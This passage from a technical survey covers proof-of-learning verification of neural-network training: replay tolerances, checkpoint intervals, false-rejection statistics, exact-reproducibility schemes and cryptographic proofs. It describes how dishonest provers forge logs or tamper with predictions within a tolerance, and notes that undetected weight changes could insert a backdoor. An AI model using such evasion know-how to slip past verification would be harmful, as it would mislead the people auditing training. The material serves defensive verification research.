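The tolerance δ must be wide enough to accept honest logs and narrow enough to reject false ones. A longer checkpoint interval k usually increases the reproduction error of honest logs, which raises the lower limit on δ. The upper limit depends mainly on how far the weights move during a segment. Once δ is about as large as that distance, a segment can pass even if the logged update barely resembles the replayed one.

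### How honest failures add up

One failed segment is enough to reject a log, so an honest prover has to pass every check. Suppose each check accepts an honest segment with probability p. Jia and colleagues treat the noise in different segments as independent, so a log passes n checks with probability:

pⁿ

If each honest segment passes with probability 99.9 percent, an honest log with 200 checked segments passes with probability 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82 percent. The verifier would wrongly reject almost one honest log in five. To accept 99 percent of honest logs, it must accept each honest segment with probability 0.99^(1/200), or about 99.995 percent, which allows about one wrong rejection in 20,000 segments.

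The table shows the same calculation for other numbers of checks on the 78,000-step ResNet-20 run:

| Segments replayed | Honest logs that pass at 99.9% per segment | Wrong rejections allowed for 99% of honest logs to pass |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 97.5% | 1 in 2,500 |
| 200 (one per epoch) | 82% | 1 in 20,000 |
| 780 (all, at k = 100) | 46% | 1 in 78,000 |
| 78,000 (all, at k = 1) | Almost none | 1 in 7.8 million |

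When the checkpoint interval is short, a verifier who replays a fixed share of the run makes more checks, so each check needs a lower failure rate. But the error in each segment is smaller, so the tolerance δ may still be lower.

Even if failures in a real log are not independent, the chance of at least one is at most the number of checks times the average failure rate. For 200 checks with an average pass rate of 99.9 percent, that limit is 20 percent, close to the 18 percent expected if failures are independent. But the average can be this high even if a few honest provers fail every time. If one honest log in 1,000 came from a GPU that the verifier had not allowed for, all its segments could fail while the other 999 logs passed, and the average would still be 99.9 percent per segment.

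False rejections also compound when one model builds on another, because the verifier needs the earlier model's log as well. If each honest log passes 82 percent of the time, a chain of five would pass only 37 percent of the time. Jia and colleagues name this as a limit on very long chains.

How much wider δ must be to reach a higher pass rate depends on how common large errors are. If honest errors followed a bell curve, a tolerance 3.1 standard deviations above the average would accept 99.9 percent of segments, and 3.9 standard deviations would accept 99.995 percent. If errors twice as large were instead a quarter as common, the verifier would have to make δ about 4.5 times (√20) as wide to get the same twentyfold cut in failures.

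Such low failure rates are hard to measure. If a verifier replays n honest segments and none fails, it can be 95 percent confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. To confirm a rate below 1 in 20,000, it would need to replay about 60,000 honest segments without a failure. With one checkpoint per epoch, that is 300 complete ResNet-20 runs. In practice, verifiers measure far fewer segments and add a safety margin.

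More replays can also reduce wrong rejections without a wider δ. Su and colleagues have a committee of verifiers repeat the same checks and decide by majority. If each of five verifiers independently rejected 1 percent of honest segments, a majority would reject only about one honest segment in 100,000. This takes five times as much computation as using one verifier, and it helps only with noise on the verifiers' side. If the logged checkpoint is unusually far from a typical result, all five verifiers will measure a large error.

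Wrong rejections can also cost honest provers money. In the system of Su and colleagues, a prover who fails the audit loses its payment and some or all of a deposit. They calculate that no deposit can make honest training the better choice unless the verifier catches cheating more often than it rejects honest logs.

### Rules for setting the tolerance

According to Jia and colleagues, the right δ depends on the hardware, the model, the data, the training settings and k, so the verifier should calibrate it before checking a log. As a shortcut, they suggest setting δ to the average of a few updates during training.

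How strict this rule is depends on which updates the verifier averages. If it averages updates over whole segments, δ is as large as a typical segment's update, so a replay could miss the logged checkpoint by the entire distance the weights moved and still pass. If it averages single steps and then checks segments of 100 steps, δ is only about a tenth of the segment's update when the steps point in unrelated directions, and a hundredth when they all point the same way.

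The other shortcut, which Jia and colleagues use in practice, is to set the tolerance at 1 percent of d_ref, or an ℓ2 distance of 0.71 for ResNet-20. At k = 1, this tolerance falls between the honest error of 0.1 percent of d_ref and the 4.8 percent that the first false logs produced.

However, the honest error grows with k, while d_ref stays fixed. Starting from 0.1 percent of d_ref, the error would reach 1 percent after 100 steps under the square-root law, and after only 10 under linear growth. At longer intervals, honest logs would start to fail. For segments of 100 steps, the default limit in the released code is 14 times as wide as this rule allows.

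A verifier can avoid the problem by measuring honest replays at the interval it plans to use. Choi and colleagues repeat honest segments and use the distances between the repeats as a reference for the tolerance. Su and colleagues, whose check compares gradients, replay a short early stretch of training on ten types of GPU. They record the largest honest difference for each component of the gradient, summarise these differences as percentiles, and multiply the percentiles by three.

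The early stretch is a cautious choice because honest differences were largest at the start of training. Su and colleagues first tested the boundary without the factor of three, calibrating it on 100 steps and applying it to the next 3,000 in seven set-ups covering language, vision and image-generation models. In the worst case, 13 of the 3,000 honest steps (0.433 percent) failed. A verifier who sampled 5 percent of those steps would have had about a 49 percent chance of picking at least one of the 13 (1 − 0.95¹³), so the boundary needs a safety factor.

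With the factor of three, they reused boundaries in settings other than the ones they had calibrated for:

- After a change of verifier GPU, no honest segment failed.
- After a change in the layers trained or the maximum input length, at most 0.1 percent failed.
- A boundary from mathematics problems rejected 1.1 percent of honest segments from a general instruction dataset, while the reverse caused no failures.

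These rates are low, but they may not be low enough. Su and colleagues assume that 0.5 percent of honest logs fail. At one of their recommended settings, an audit covers 25 segments of 2,000 steps each, so no more than one honest segment in 5,000 can fail if that assumption is to hold. Each reuse test had 1,000 single-step segments, which is too few to confirm such a low rate and gives little evidence about longer segments. If 1.1 percent of honest segments failed, the audit would reject 24 percent of honest logs.

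Calibration may also become less stable as the interval grows. For Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion weights, removing one calibration segment changed the boundary for absolute gradient differences by at most about 10 percent at k = 1, but by as much as 38 percent at k = 400. This is partly because there were at most 40 segments to calibrate on at k = 400, compared with up to 400 at k = 1.

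The verifier should set the tolerance on one group of replays and test it on another. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification of Nondeterministic Compound AI* (2026) gives an example from outside training, in which a threshold separates repeated outputs of AI workflows from unrelated ones. An earlier version reported perfect separation, partly because it tested the threshold on the same pairs it had used to choose it. On separate pairs, the revised method wrongly rejected one of 45 honest repeats and wrongly accepted one of 105 unrelated outputs.

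### The smallest and largest useful tolerance

Fang and colleagues reject a single δ for the whole run and consider a separate tolerance for each step, which can depend on the current weights and on settings such as the learning rate. The verifier could then be stricter later in training, when a tolerance set from the first steps may be wider than necessary for honest replays to pass.

They prove that for any given rate of honest acceptance there is a smallest tolerance that achieves it. The tolerance is the radius of a ball around the average honest update. At radius zero, the ball contains essentially no honest updates. As the radius increases, the share of honest updates inside rises without jumps, so there must be a smallest radius at which it reaches the target, such as 99.995 percent.

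The result holds for ℓ2 distance and other common measures, including cosine distance. It assumes that no single update has a positive probability. If updates could be reproduced exactly, this assumption would fail and a tolerance of zero would be enough.

Fang and colleagues prove a similar theorem for the upper limit. If false updates also follow a smooth distribution, there is a largest tolerance that keeps the false acceptance rate below a chosen maximum.

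These two values set the range of tolerances a verifier can use. If honest logs need a tolerance of at least 0.02 of d_ref and the limit on accepted false logs requires at most 0.05, any value in between works. If a longer checkpoint interval raises the honest requirement to 0.08 while the upper limit stays at 0.05, no tolerance can meet both targets. The verifier must then reject more honest logs, accept more false ones, shorten the interval or reduce the noise.

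The theorems do not show how to calculate the smallest or largest tolerance. The smallest depends on the distribution of honest noise, which is unknown. The largest depends on the distribution of false updates, which a dishonest prover can change once it knows the tolerance. Fang and colleagues leave constructing an optimal check as an open problem.

The theorem's radius is a distance from the average honest update, which the verifier does not know. The verifier instead compares one logged update with one replay, and each contains its own noise. If the noise is independent and affects many weights about equally, the two updates are about √2 times as far from each other as each is from the average. A verifier who used the theorem's radius without increasing it by this factor could reject nearly every honest segment.

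### Why the length of the update matters

For the segment that begins at W_t, let g be the logged update and g′ the replayed one:

g = W_(t+k) − W_t

g′ = W′_(t+k) − W_t

Both start from the same checkpoint, so the reproduction error is the distance between their end points:

ε = ‖g − g′‖

This distance can't exceed ‖g‖ + ‖g′‖, so if both updates are shorter than δ/2, the segment passes regardless of their directions, even if δ is a tiny fraction of d_ref.

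As a rough model of ResNet-20, suppose its weights follow a random walk and finish one reference distance (d_ref = 71.4) from where they started after 78,000 steps. Each step would then be about 71.4/√78,000 ≈ 0.26 long. A tolerance δ of a hundredth of d_ref, or 0.71, would be almost three times the length of a one-step update, so almost any update of that size would pass. At k = 100, the typical update would be about 2.6 long and δ would be 28 percent of it. At k = 390, δ would be 14 percent of the typical update.

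With δ fixed in this way, the check is weakest at the shortest interval, so a verifier who shortens the interval also needs to reduce δ.

To judge whether an interval is usable, the verifier should compare the honest error with the length of the update at that interval. The ratio can fall, stay level or rise with k. The table starts from a ratio of 1 percent at k = 1:

| Honest error | Length of update | k = 1 | k = 100 | k = 400 |
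|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows as √k | Grows as k | 1% | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| Grows as √k | Grows as √k | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Grows as k | Grows as k | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Grows as k | Grows as √k | 1% | 10% | 20% |
| Random noise, amplified 1% a step | Grows as √k | 1% | 1.8% | 19% |

A longer interval makes the check more discriminating in the top row and less discriminating in the bottom two. The interval is too long once the ratio approaches one, because any tolerance that accepts honest replays would then be about as large as the update.

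Long intervals do not always have this problem. Choi and colleagues replayed 1,000-step segments of GPT-2 training in which they had secretly added data to one segment. Adding 5 percent computer code, or 50 percent more of the usual web text, moved the logged checkpoint further from the replay than honest repeats were from each other. The added data was not designed to escape detection, though.

### A tolerance relative to the update

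Instead of fixing δ in advance, Fang and colleagues propose scaling it to the shorter of the two updates. A segment passes if:

‖g − g′‖ < α · min(‖g‖, ‖g′‖)

The verifier chooses the constant α. This rule limits how much the updates can differ in direction as well as in length. Fang and colleagues prove that a suitable α exists for any limit on the angle between the updates, and the law of cosines gives the exact relationship.

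Let a be the length of the shorter update, xa the length of the longer one (so x is at least 1) and θ the angle between them. The squared error is:

‖g − g′‖² = a²(1 + x² − 2x cos θ)

For the segment to pass, this must be less than α²a². Rearranging gives:

cos θ > (1 + x² − α²) / 2x

The right-hand side is smallest when the updates have equal lengths (x = 1), so this case allows the widest angle:

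cos θ > 1 − α²/2

Because 1 − cos θ equals 2 sin²(θ/2), the limit on the angle is:

θ < 2 · arcsin(α/2)

At α = 1, the widest case is an equilateral triangle whose sides are the two updates and the error, so the limit is 60 degrees. The rule also prevents the longer update from exceeding 1 + α times the length of the shorter one:

| α | Largest angle | Largest ratio of lengths |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.7° | 1.1 |
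| 0.5 | 29° | 1.5 |
| 1 | 60° | 2 |

Comparing the error with the shorter update makes the rule stricter. If the verifier compared it only with the logged update, α = 1 would allow angles of up to 90 degrees. Choi and colleagues calculate relative error by dividing by the average of the two lengths. A limit of 1 there gives the same 60-degree bound, but one update could be three times as long as the other.

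A 60-degree limit easily excludes unrelated updates. In a space with 270,000 dimensions, one for each weight of ResNet-20, two random directions are almost always within half a degree of perpendicular. But the limit is loose for an honest replay, because two updates of equal length that are 60 degrees apart differ by as much as the weights moved in the whole segment.

Fang and colleagues tested α = 1 on the two image classifiers from the original experiments. Two kinds of false log that had passed with a fixed tolerance of 0.8 percent of d_ref consistently failed with the relative tolerance. An honest model trained at a learning rate 100 times lower than usual passed in all five runs.

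The low learning rate was a useful test because it shortens the updates, which raises the relative error if the noise stays the same size. Jia and colleagues saw little change in error at learning rates below about 0.1, which suggests that the relative error could rise this way in practice. Learning rates usually fall during training, so an honest prover would be most likely to fail verification near the end.

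Five runs at α = 1 provide little evidence about stricter settings. Rounding a ResNet-20 checkpoint to 16 bits shifts it by about 0.009. At α = 0.1, the update would have to be longer than 0.09 for the tolerance to cover that error alone. Fang and colleagues do not claim that α = 1 is the best value, and they leave open whether a dishonest prover could pass even an optimal check.

### Tampering within a measured tolerance

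The most direct evidence on how spacing affects the room for cheating comes from Su and colleagues. They simulated a prover who knew the rule and tried to change 100 chosen predictions while staying within the tolerance. For the ℓ2 check, they set the tolerance from the largest distance in honest replays at each interval. The table shows the share of the chosen predictions that changed:

| Model | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 400 | k = 2,000 |
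|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large (text classifier) | 2% | 4% | 5% | 11% | 11% |
| Qwen3-4B (language model) | 0% | 5% | 13% | 31% | 100% |
| ResNet-152 (image classifier) | 60% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

At longer checkpoint intervals, the tolerance needed to accept honest replays also let more tampering through. The rate of successful tampering rose only slightly for BERT-large, but the language model went from fully protected to fully exposed. For ResNet-152, even the one-step tolerance was too wide, so closer checkpoints alone would not have solved the problem.

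These figures are for predictions that were already close calls, so the same tampering would probably change fewer ordinary predictions. Su and colleagues built the ℓ2 check themselves, as a comparison for their own method.

Su and colleagues' percentile check on gradients allowed no changed predictions at any of these intervals. One reason may be that gradient changes reflect the curvature of the loss, which a distance between weights ignores. An error in a steeply curved direction changes the gradient more than an error of equal length in a nearly flat one. The gradient check misses errors in completely flat directions because they leave the gradient unchanged. Su and colleagues therefore limit their claims to deviations that are visible in the gradient.

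Ordinary shortcuts were much easier to catch. Su and colleagues tested four, including leaving out a tenth of each batch and secretly using lower precision, at intervals of up to 4,000 steps, and none passed the gradient check. At k = 1, the typical gradient difference was about 700 to 2.4 million times the boundary. The exact width of the tolerance therefore matters most when a prover makes small changes designed to fit inside it.

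Su and colleagues use the two limits on the tolerance to choose the checkpoint interval. The verifier sets a maximum for the rate at which it rejects honest proofs and a maximum for the strength of tampering that could still pass. It then uses the longest interval that satisfies both.

### What the published attacks show

Zhang and colleagues produced false logs for a CIFAR-100 model that passed verification with a checkpoint interval of k = 100 and a tolerance of δ = 0.1, a tenth of the reference distance. When Fang and colleagues reduced both values tenfold, they could not get the attack to converge. They conclude that the verifier should choose k, because a prover who controls the interval can also make a wide tolerance necessary.

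This result supports shorter intervals but does not show how much they help by themselves, since the interval and the tolerance changed together. Another team might have found a way to make the attack work at the smaller values.

Fang and colleagues then produced false logs that took less computation to make and passed with a small fixed δ, even when the verifier replayed every segment. They argue that no fixed tolerance is enough, because reducing δ further would eventually make honest logs fail. They also produced false logs that passed the largest-updates check with Q = 5, as long as the verifier replayed no more than the five expected segments per epoch.

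The largest-updates check fails for a reason unrelated to the choice of δ. Checking a sample of segments can verify the whole log only if a false segment anywhere else guarantees that at least one sampled segment fails. Fang and colleagues call such a sample representative, and no one knows how to find a small one. The largest-updates check considers only the size of each update, not how the updates relate to one another. A relative tolerance does not fix this, because it applies only to the segments that the verifier replays.

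### Other ways to limit false logs

Fang and colleagues support the original scheme's use of hashes to commit the prover to its data, which gives the prover less freedom to construct a log that falls within the tolerance. They found that the attack by Zhang and colleagues depended on access to the training data.

Choi and colleagues also take away the prover's control over the order of the data and the starting weights. Their method computes a cryptographic hash of the whole dataset and a number the prover chooses, then uses the hash to seed a random-number generator that sets the starting weights and the order of the examples. Changing one bit of one example produces a completely different order, so a prover can't adjust the data to suit weights it already has.

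The method also requires the prover to save at least two checkpoints per epoch, because the verifier's statistical test can show only whether an example belongs to the segment that the log lists. For the ResNet-20 run, the interval can be at most 195 steps. The method does not work for reinforcement learning, where the training data is not known in advance.

Checking more of the log would make it harder to hide false segments. Besides random checks, Jia and colleagues suggest raising Q and testing the model's performance from time to time. But performance tests would miss subtle tampering. In one experiment by Su and colleagues, tampering changed all ten targeted predictions of a ResNet-152 but lowered its overall accuracy only from 93.14 to 93.06 percent.

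Replaying more of the training takes more computation, but the increase can be moderate. In *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024), checking 50 of 1,000 epochs took 6.1 percent of the training time. The paper attributes the published attacks' success to the original scheme's error tolerance, and argues that its own mechanism prevents those attacks.

The tests by Choi and colleagues take little compute and need no replay, so the verifier can run them on every segment. They work because language models temporarily do better on text they have just seen than on similar text held back from training. For each segment, the verifier measures how much more the model improved on a sample of the claimed data than on held-back text.

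The same measurements give an upper limit on how much of the data the prover skipped. The limit uses a threshold that 10 percent of the held-back examples fall below in improvement. If the prover had skipped all the claimed data, about 10 percent of the claimed examples should fall below it too. If only 2 percent do, the prover skipped at most about 20 percent of the claimed data. In tests on GPT-2 with 20 random seeds, the limit separated complete segments from ones with even small amounts of skipped data.

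This test does not depend on δ, so numerical noise in the replay cannot make it miss a false segment. But it cannot detect data that the prover never disclosed, because the verifier does not know which examples to test. Choi and colleagues rely on replay to detect undisclosed data, and acknowledge that a prover could still add a modest amount to a few segments without being caught. Their method also misses small changes to the weights, which could be enough to insert a backdoor.

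## Does exact reproducibility remove the trade-off?

Exact reproducibility removes only part of the trade-off. If a replay matches the logged weights bit for bit, the tolerance δ can be zero and reproduction error no longer limits the checkpoint interval k. But the interval still affects how much the prover stores and how many steps someone has to replay to settle a disagreement. Exactness also slows training. The slowdown was about 1 percent in one test on a single type of hardware, and more than fivefold in a large run that other types of hardware can reproduce.

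### What changes when the error is zero

Two runs that round identically at every step stay identical, no matter how long the segment is. A verifier could therefore replay all 78,000 steps of the ResNet-20 run and compare only the final weights.

The prover can then publish hashes instead of weights. SHA-256, a standard hash function, turns a file of any size into 32 bytes, and changing one bit of the file gives a completely different result. Hashes of the ResNet-20 weights after every step would take 2.5 MB, compared with 84 GB for the weights themselves.

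With zero tolerance, the verifier also rejects even small changes to the weights in the segments it replays, but other segments remain unchecked.

The drawback is that a hash check rejects harmless differences as well as serious ones. It would have rejected the honest LeNet log that Suliman and colleagues replayed on a different GPU model, although the error was only about 10⁻⁶. A single hardware fault could also make an honest segment fail, even if it barely changed the weights. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) cites evidence that chips sometimes corrupt data without warning during language-model training.

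### Why noisy replay rules out hash trees

Jia and colleagues considered using a Merkle tree to reduce storage. The prover hashes each checkpoint, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash, the root, remains. The root commits the prover to every checkpoint. They decided against it because the verifier's weights would differ slightly from the logged ones and therefore have unrelated hashes. In the 2021 test, deterministic operations had reduced this error but not removed it.

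A Merkle tree can still be useful with noisy replay if the prover also keeps the weights. In Nguyen and colleagues' scheme, the prover commits to each epoch by publishing the root of such a tree. The verifier checks the selected checkpoints against this root, then checks that its replay matches them within a tolerance. The hashes stop the prover from changing its log, but the verifier still has to compare the weights.

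Jia and colleagues mention two tools that might make hashes tolerate small errors. Locality-sensitive hashing is designed to give nearby inputs the same code and distant inputs different ones. A fuzzy extractor recovers the same key from slightly different readings of the same source, such as a fingerprint.

Rounding the weights before hashing them would not be enough. If both parties round to a grid with spacing w, two values that differ by e will round to different grid points with a probability of about e/w. For all 270,000 weights of ResNet-20 to match 99 percent of the time, w must be about 27 million times e. The average one-step difference in 2021 was about 0.0001, which would require a grid spacing of 2,700. Typical weights are around 0.1, so every model would round to zero and have the same hash.

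A better design could compare a few summaries of the weights rather than every weight, but it would still need a tolerance for how far apart two matching models can be. Jia and colleagues note that this tolerance would have to work for every choice of k, training length and number of checked segments, and they leave the design to future work.

### Sharing the rounding decisions

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) makes rounding work by having the prover share some of its rounding decisions. Both parties calculate in 64-bit precision and round to 32 bits after each layer, in the forward and backward passes. Differences between GPUs start in the last digits of the 64-bit numbers, so rounding usually removes them.

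Rounding alone fails when the two results fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. Suppose both parties round to whole numbers. If the prover gets 4.4999 and the verifier gets 4.5001, they round to 4 and 5. To prevent this mismatch, the prover records "down", and the verifier then rounds down to 4 as well.

The prover records a rounding direction only for values near a rounding boundary and writes "ignore" for the rest, because copying every decision could introduce errors. For example, if the prover gets 4.0001 and the verifier gets 3.9999, both round to 4, but copying the prover's "down" would take the verifier to 3.

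The researchers tested this on three Nvidia GPUs, the A40, Titan XP and RTX 2080 Ti. They trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs and fine-tuned GPT-2 (117 million weights) on Shakespeare for one epoch. The replay matched exactly for every pairing of GPUs.

Without the shared decisions, runs on different GPUs moved steadily apart, even with the same random seed and deterministic algorithms. Rounding from 64 to 32 bits without the log did not prevent this. Across ten pairs of models, the average ℓ2 distance was 1.1 when the GPUs differed and 133 when the data order differed. The hardware effect was therefore under 1 percent of the data-order effect, much smaller than the nearly complete separation that Jia and colleagues found after a full replay. The two results are not directly comparable because the training set-ups differ.

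Random numbers needed separate treatment. With the same seed, one of PyTorch's generators gave identical results across several GPUs only when generating up to 40,960 numbers at a time, so longer lists had to be generated in pieces.

The table shows the cost of one training step:

| | ResNet-50 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding log, one byte per decision | 456 MB | 92 MB |
| Rounding log, packed and compressed | 96 MB | 20 MB |
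| Time without rounding or disk writes | 24 s | 8 s |
| Prover's time | 28 s | 11 s |
| Verifier's time | 31 s | 13.5 s |

The times come from an unoptimised prototype, so the ratios are more informative than the seconds. The prover took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as it would have without rounding and disk writes, and the verifier 1.3 to 1.7 times.

Storage is the larger problem. The log records every layer's output at every step, so a longer checkpoint interval does not shrink it. For the whole ResNet-50 run of about 78,000 steps, the compressed log would take about 7.5 TB, roughly as much as saving the 32-bit weights after every step.

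For GPT-2, Srivastava and colleagues report that their smallest log takes 18 MB per step, less than 1/140 the size of a 2.78 GB checkpoint. That comparison assumes that ordinary proof-of-learning saves a checkpoint at every step. With checkpoints more than about 150 steps apart, it would need less storage than the log.

Almost all of the log of rounding decisions is unnecessary. For ResNet-50, the verifier changed its rounding only about 25 times per step, out of roughly 456 million recorded decisions. In these tests, rounding more coarsely removed the need for corrections without reducing accuracy, but it slowed training. A prover that could predict which values would need correcting could make the log far smaller.

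The log also gives a dishonest prover some influence over the result, because the verifier follows the prover's logged decisions near the boundaries. Srivastava and colleagues consider this influence small because few values are affected and the prover must still use the agreed data and settings. They leave a full analysis to future work.

### Finding the first disagreement

With exact replay, two parties can use hashes to find where their runs first differ. In the scheme of Srivastava and colleagues, the verifier repeats the whole training run and builds its own Merkle tree. If the root matches the prover's, the log passes. Otherwise, the two parties compare hashes from the top of the tree down. At each level, they follow the left branch if its hashes differ and the right branch if they don't, until they reach the first checkpoint that doesn't match.

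The checkpoint before the mismatched one does match, so both parties agree on the weights at the start of the disputed segment. A judge with little computing power can take those weights from either party, check them against the agreed hash and replay only that segment.

Each round halves the number of checkpoints left to search, so n checkpoints need about log₂(n) rounds, rounded up. For the ResNet-20 run of 78,000 steps:

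| Checkpoint interval (k) | Checkpoints | Search rounds | Steps in disputed segment | Storage for weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78,000 | 17 | 1 | 84 GB |
| 12 | 6,500 | 13 | 12 | 7 GB |
| 39 | 2,000 | 11 | 39 | 2.2 GB |
| 390 | 200 | 8 | 390 | 216 MB |

Reducing k from 390 to 12 adds only five short exchanges and makes the disputed segment about 32 times shorter, but storing the weights takes about 32 times as much space. If the parties keep only hashes, storage is negligible at any of these intervals, but one of them must retrain from the beginning to recover the weights at the start of the disputed segment. That could take almost as long as the original run.

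This method takes much more computation than checking a sample of segments, because the verifier repeats the whole run, but it checks every segment. If several verifiers repeat the run, one honest verifier is enough to detect a false log.

### Settling disputes with a referee

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system for clients who cannot repeat the training themselves. The client gives the same job to at least two provers. If their final hashes match, the client accepts the result. If the hashes differ, a referee with limited computing power, possibly the client itself, finds out which prover was wrong.

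The provers first narrow the dispute to one training step. Each saves N checkpoints at equal intervals and sends the hashes to the referee, which identifies the first segment where they differ. The provers replay that segment with N more closely spaced checkpoints, and repeat the process until a single step remains. The share of the original training that each has to repeat is:

1/N + 1/N² + 1/N³ + … = 1/(N − 1)

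At N = 20, the provers would repeat about 5.3 percent of the run. For the ResNet-20 run, the initial checkpoints would be 3,900 steps, or ten epochs, apart, and the provers would replay 3,900 steps, then 195, then about 10. At N = 100, they would repeat only about 1 percent of the run but store five times as many checkpoints. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, 20 copies of the 32-bit weights take up about 640 GB and 100 copies about 3.2 TB.

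Such long intervals would be risky if replay were noisy, but here they only increase the computation needed to settle a dispute. An honest run that nobody disputes never needs to be replayed.

The referee can settle the final disputed step without running all of it. The provers send hashes of the inputs and outputs of each operation in the step, such as a matrix multiplication, and the referee finds the first operation on which they disagree. If they used different inputs or a different operation, the referee can usually tell which prover is wrong from the hashes and the model's specification. If only their outputs differ, it repeats that one operation. Arun and colleagues estimate that this takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

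Verde gives the right result if at least one prover is honest. If all of them cheat, the referee accepts a wrong result. The provers could also fail together, for example if they rent machines from the same data centre.

To make honest results match, the researchers wrote a library called RepOps that fixes the order of arithmetic. In a matrix multiplication, each entry of the result is a sum of many products. RepOps lets a GPU calculate different entries in parallel but adds the products within each entry in a fixed order. This doesn't always leave enough parallel work to keep all the GPU's processors busy.

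RepOps made training a 1-billion-parameter Llama model take 67 percent longer on an A100 GPU with 40 GB of memory, and 374 percent longer on the older T4. DistilBERT, which has 66 million parameters, took 312 percent longer on the same A100. Using two provers doubles the computation, so even with the smallest slowdown, training takes about 3.3 times as much GPU time as one ordinary run. The experiments used 32-bit arithmetic and only one GPU per prover.

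### Exact training on many GPUs

Large models train on many GPUs that each calculate part of the gradient, so the system must also combine these parts in a fixed order. Donaghy and colleagues at Gensyn, the company behind Verde, fixed this order for OPEN-1B, a language model with 1.6 billion weights. They trained it on 400 billion tokens (words or parts of words) using 48 H100 GPUs in six machines, which took 80,957 steps over 27.8 days of active training.

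An extension of RepOps lets a single processor or GPU repeat the cluster's calculation exactly. The data order does not depend on the number of GPUs, and each random number depends only on the seed and its position in the sequence.

The prover hashed the training state after every step but released full checkpoints only every 100 steps. A full checkpoint needs about 10 bytes per weight, or 16 GB, so the whole set takes up about 13 TB. Saving one every step would take 1.3 PB. The hashes let volunteers check each step without that much storage, but to reach a step in the middle of a segment, they must first replay the segment's earlier steps.

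The checkpoint interval therefore still matters to a volunteer with one GPU. At the speed Donaghy and colleagues measured on one eight-GPU machine, a single H100 would need about 15 minutes to replay a typical step, 25 hours for a 100-step segment, and 2.4 years for the whole run.

Exactness also slowed the original training. With all six machines, an optimised PyTorch version processed 1.14 million tokens per second, 5.2 times as many as the exact version's 217,500. Hashing each step took about six seconds and reduced the exact version's speed to 169,400 tokens per second, widening the difference to 6.7-fold. The team expects to remove most of the hashing delay by computing the hashes on the GPUs.

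These figures understate the slowdown from exactness because OPEN-1B used 8-bit numbers for much of its arithmetic, while the PyTorch version used 16-bit ones. When both versions used 16-bit numbers, the exact one was 8.8 times slower. The team chose 8 bits to save time, but the model's loss ended up about 0.2 higher than the 16-bit PyTorch version's.

Combining gradients in a fixed order took 1.13 times as long as the standard method with two machines and 3.5 times as long with six, partly because the team's method works best when the number of machines is a power of two. Clusters with thousands of GPUs may also split a model's layers or individual operations between GPUs, which the OPEN-1B run did not test.

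Rounding logs would be hard to use at this scale. GPT-2's smallest log took about 35 KB per token. At that rate, a log for 400 billion tokens would take up 14 PB, about a thousand times as much as OPEN-1B's checkpoints.

### Requiring the same hardware

Exact replay adds less overhead if the prover and verifier use the same type of GPU and the same software. *Bit-Identical Medical Deep Learning via Structured Orthogonal Initialization* (2026) replaced one non-repeatable operation in a small neural network, which made training about 1 percent slower. It gives 20 to 30 percent as the usual overhead of PyTorch's general deterministic setting. Separate runs on the same hardware produced models with identical hashes.

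Slowdowns can be larger for individual operations in language models. *Kernel Contracts* cites a slowdown of up to 37.9 percent for the backward pass of attention, the operation that relates words in a text to one another. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) reports that fixing the order of addition slowed matrix multiplication by about 20 percent in software for running language models. *EigenAI* (2026) reports a slowdown of only 2 to 5 percent. These last two figures are for running models, not training them.

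Some developers of large models may accept this drawback for their own reasons. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* describes the training software for DeepSeek-V4, a large language model from China, as end-to-end deterministic. A verifier with matching hardware could in principle replay such a run exactly.

### Searching for disputes without an exact match

A dispute search can also allow for rounding differences. In *TAO*, Yao, Su and colleagues (2025) argue that exact replay forces users to give up fast, well-tested software from GPU makers. Their system accepts small differences and searches for the first part of a calculation where the difference is too large, then repeats the search within that part until one operation is left.

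Both sides agree on the inputs to that operation, so error can build up only within it. This has a similar effect to a very short checkpoint interval. The referee rejects the operation's result if it differs by more than a worst-case limit. A committee can instead apply tighter limits based on measurements from several types of GPU. For transformers, these limits were 100 to 1,000 times tighter than the worst-case ones.

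Yao and colleagues tested four models on four types of GPU, and the measured limits led to no honest results being rejected. Their system added 0.3 percent to the running time of an 8-billion-parameter language model. They tested finished models, though, rather than training. A training version would also have to cover the backward pass and the optimiser, and track the weights over thousands of steps.

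### Cryptographic proofs of training

A cryptographic proof lets a verifier check training without replaying it. In a zero-knowledge proof of training, the prover shows that it followed a stated algorithm on data it had committed to, without revealing the data or the weights. The checkpoint interval then does not affect the verifier's work or the chance of catching a false step.

But producing these proofs takes a lot of computation. According to *zkLLMPoT* (2026), the Kaizen system needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, an image classifier. Srivastava and colleagues report that Kaizen takes 22 minutes on a simplified VGG-11 with 10 million weights, while their own method takes 6 seconds. At 15 minutes a step, proving a run of 78,000 steps would take 2.2 years.

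Some proofs are much faster. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) reports that zkDL, which runs on GPUs, can prove a step in under a second for another network with 10 million weights. At one second per step, proving 78,000 steps would take about 22 hours. The two networks have different designs, so zkDL might not prove Kaizen's task as quickly.

Language models are far larger, and *zkLLMPoT* calls it unrealistic to prove their full training directly. Its method leaves out the backward pass and the optimiser, so the computation needed for the proof does not grow with the number of training steps. The method lets an auditor check properties of the finished model but does not prove that each training step was correct.

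These proofs avoid reproduction error by using exact arithmetic. Most work with whole numbers in a finite range, where the order of addition does not change the result. The prover must convert the training calculation into this form, often by giving every value a fixed number of digits after the point. Proving an ordinary floating-point run is harder. Yao and colleagues explain that the proof would have to reproduce one exact order of operations or accept a range of results, and that current systems do not support either for real GPU software.

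The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) adds that training is harder to prove than a single use of a model because training is long and each step depends on the previous one. Much of the current research therefore aims to combine proofs of many steps efficiently.

### Whether the data and settings were legitimate

An exact match shows that the logged data and settings produce the logged weights, but not that the prover had permission to use the data or that the data are safe. If a prover adds harmful examples before training and includes them in the log, every replay will still match.

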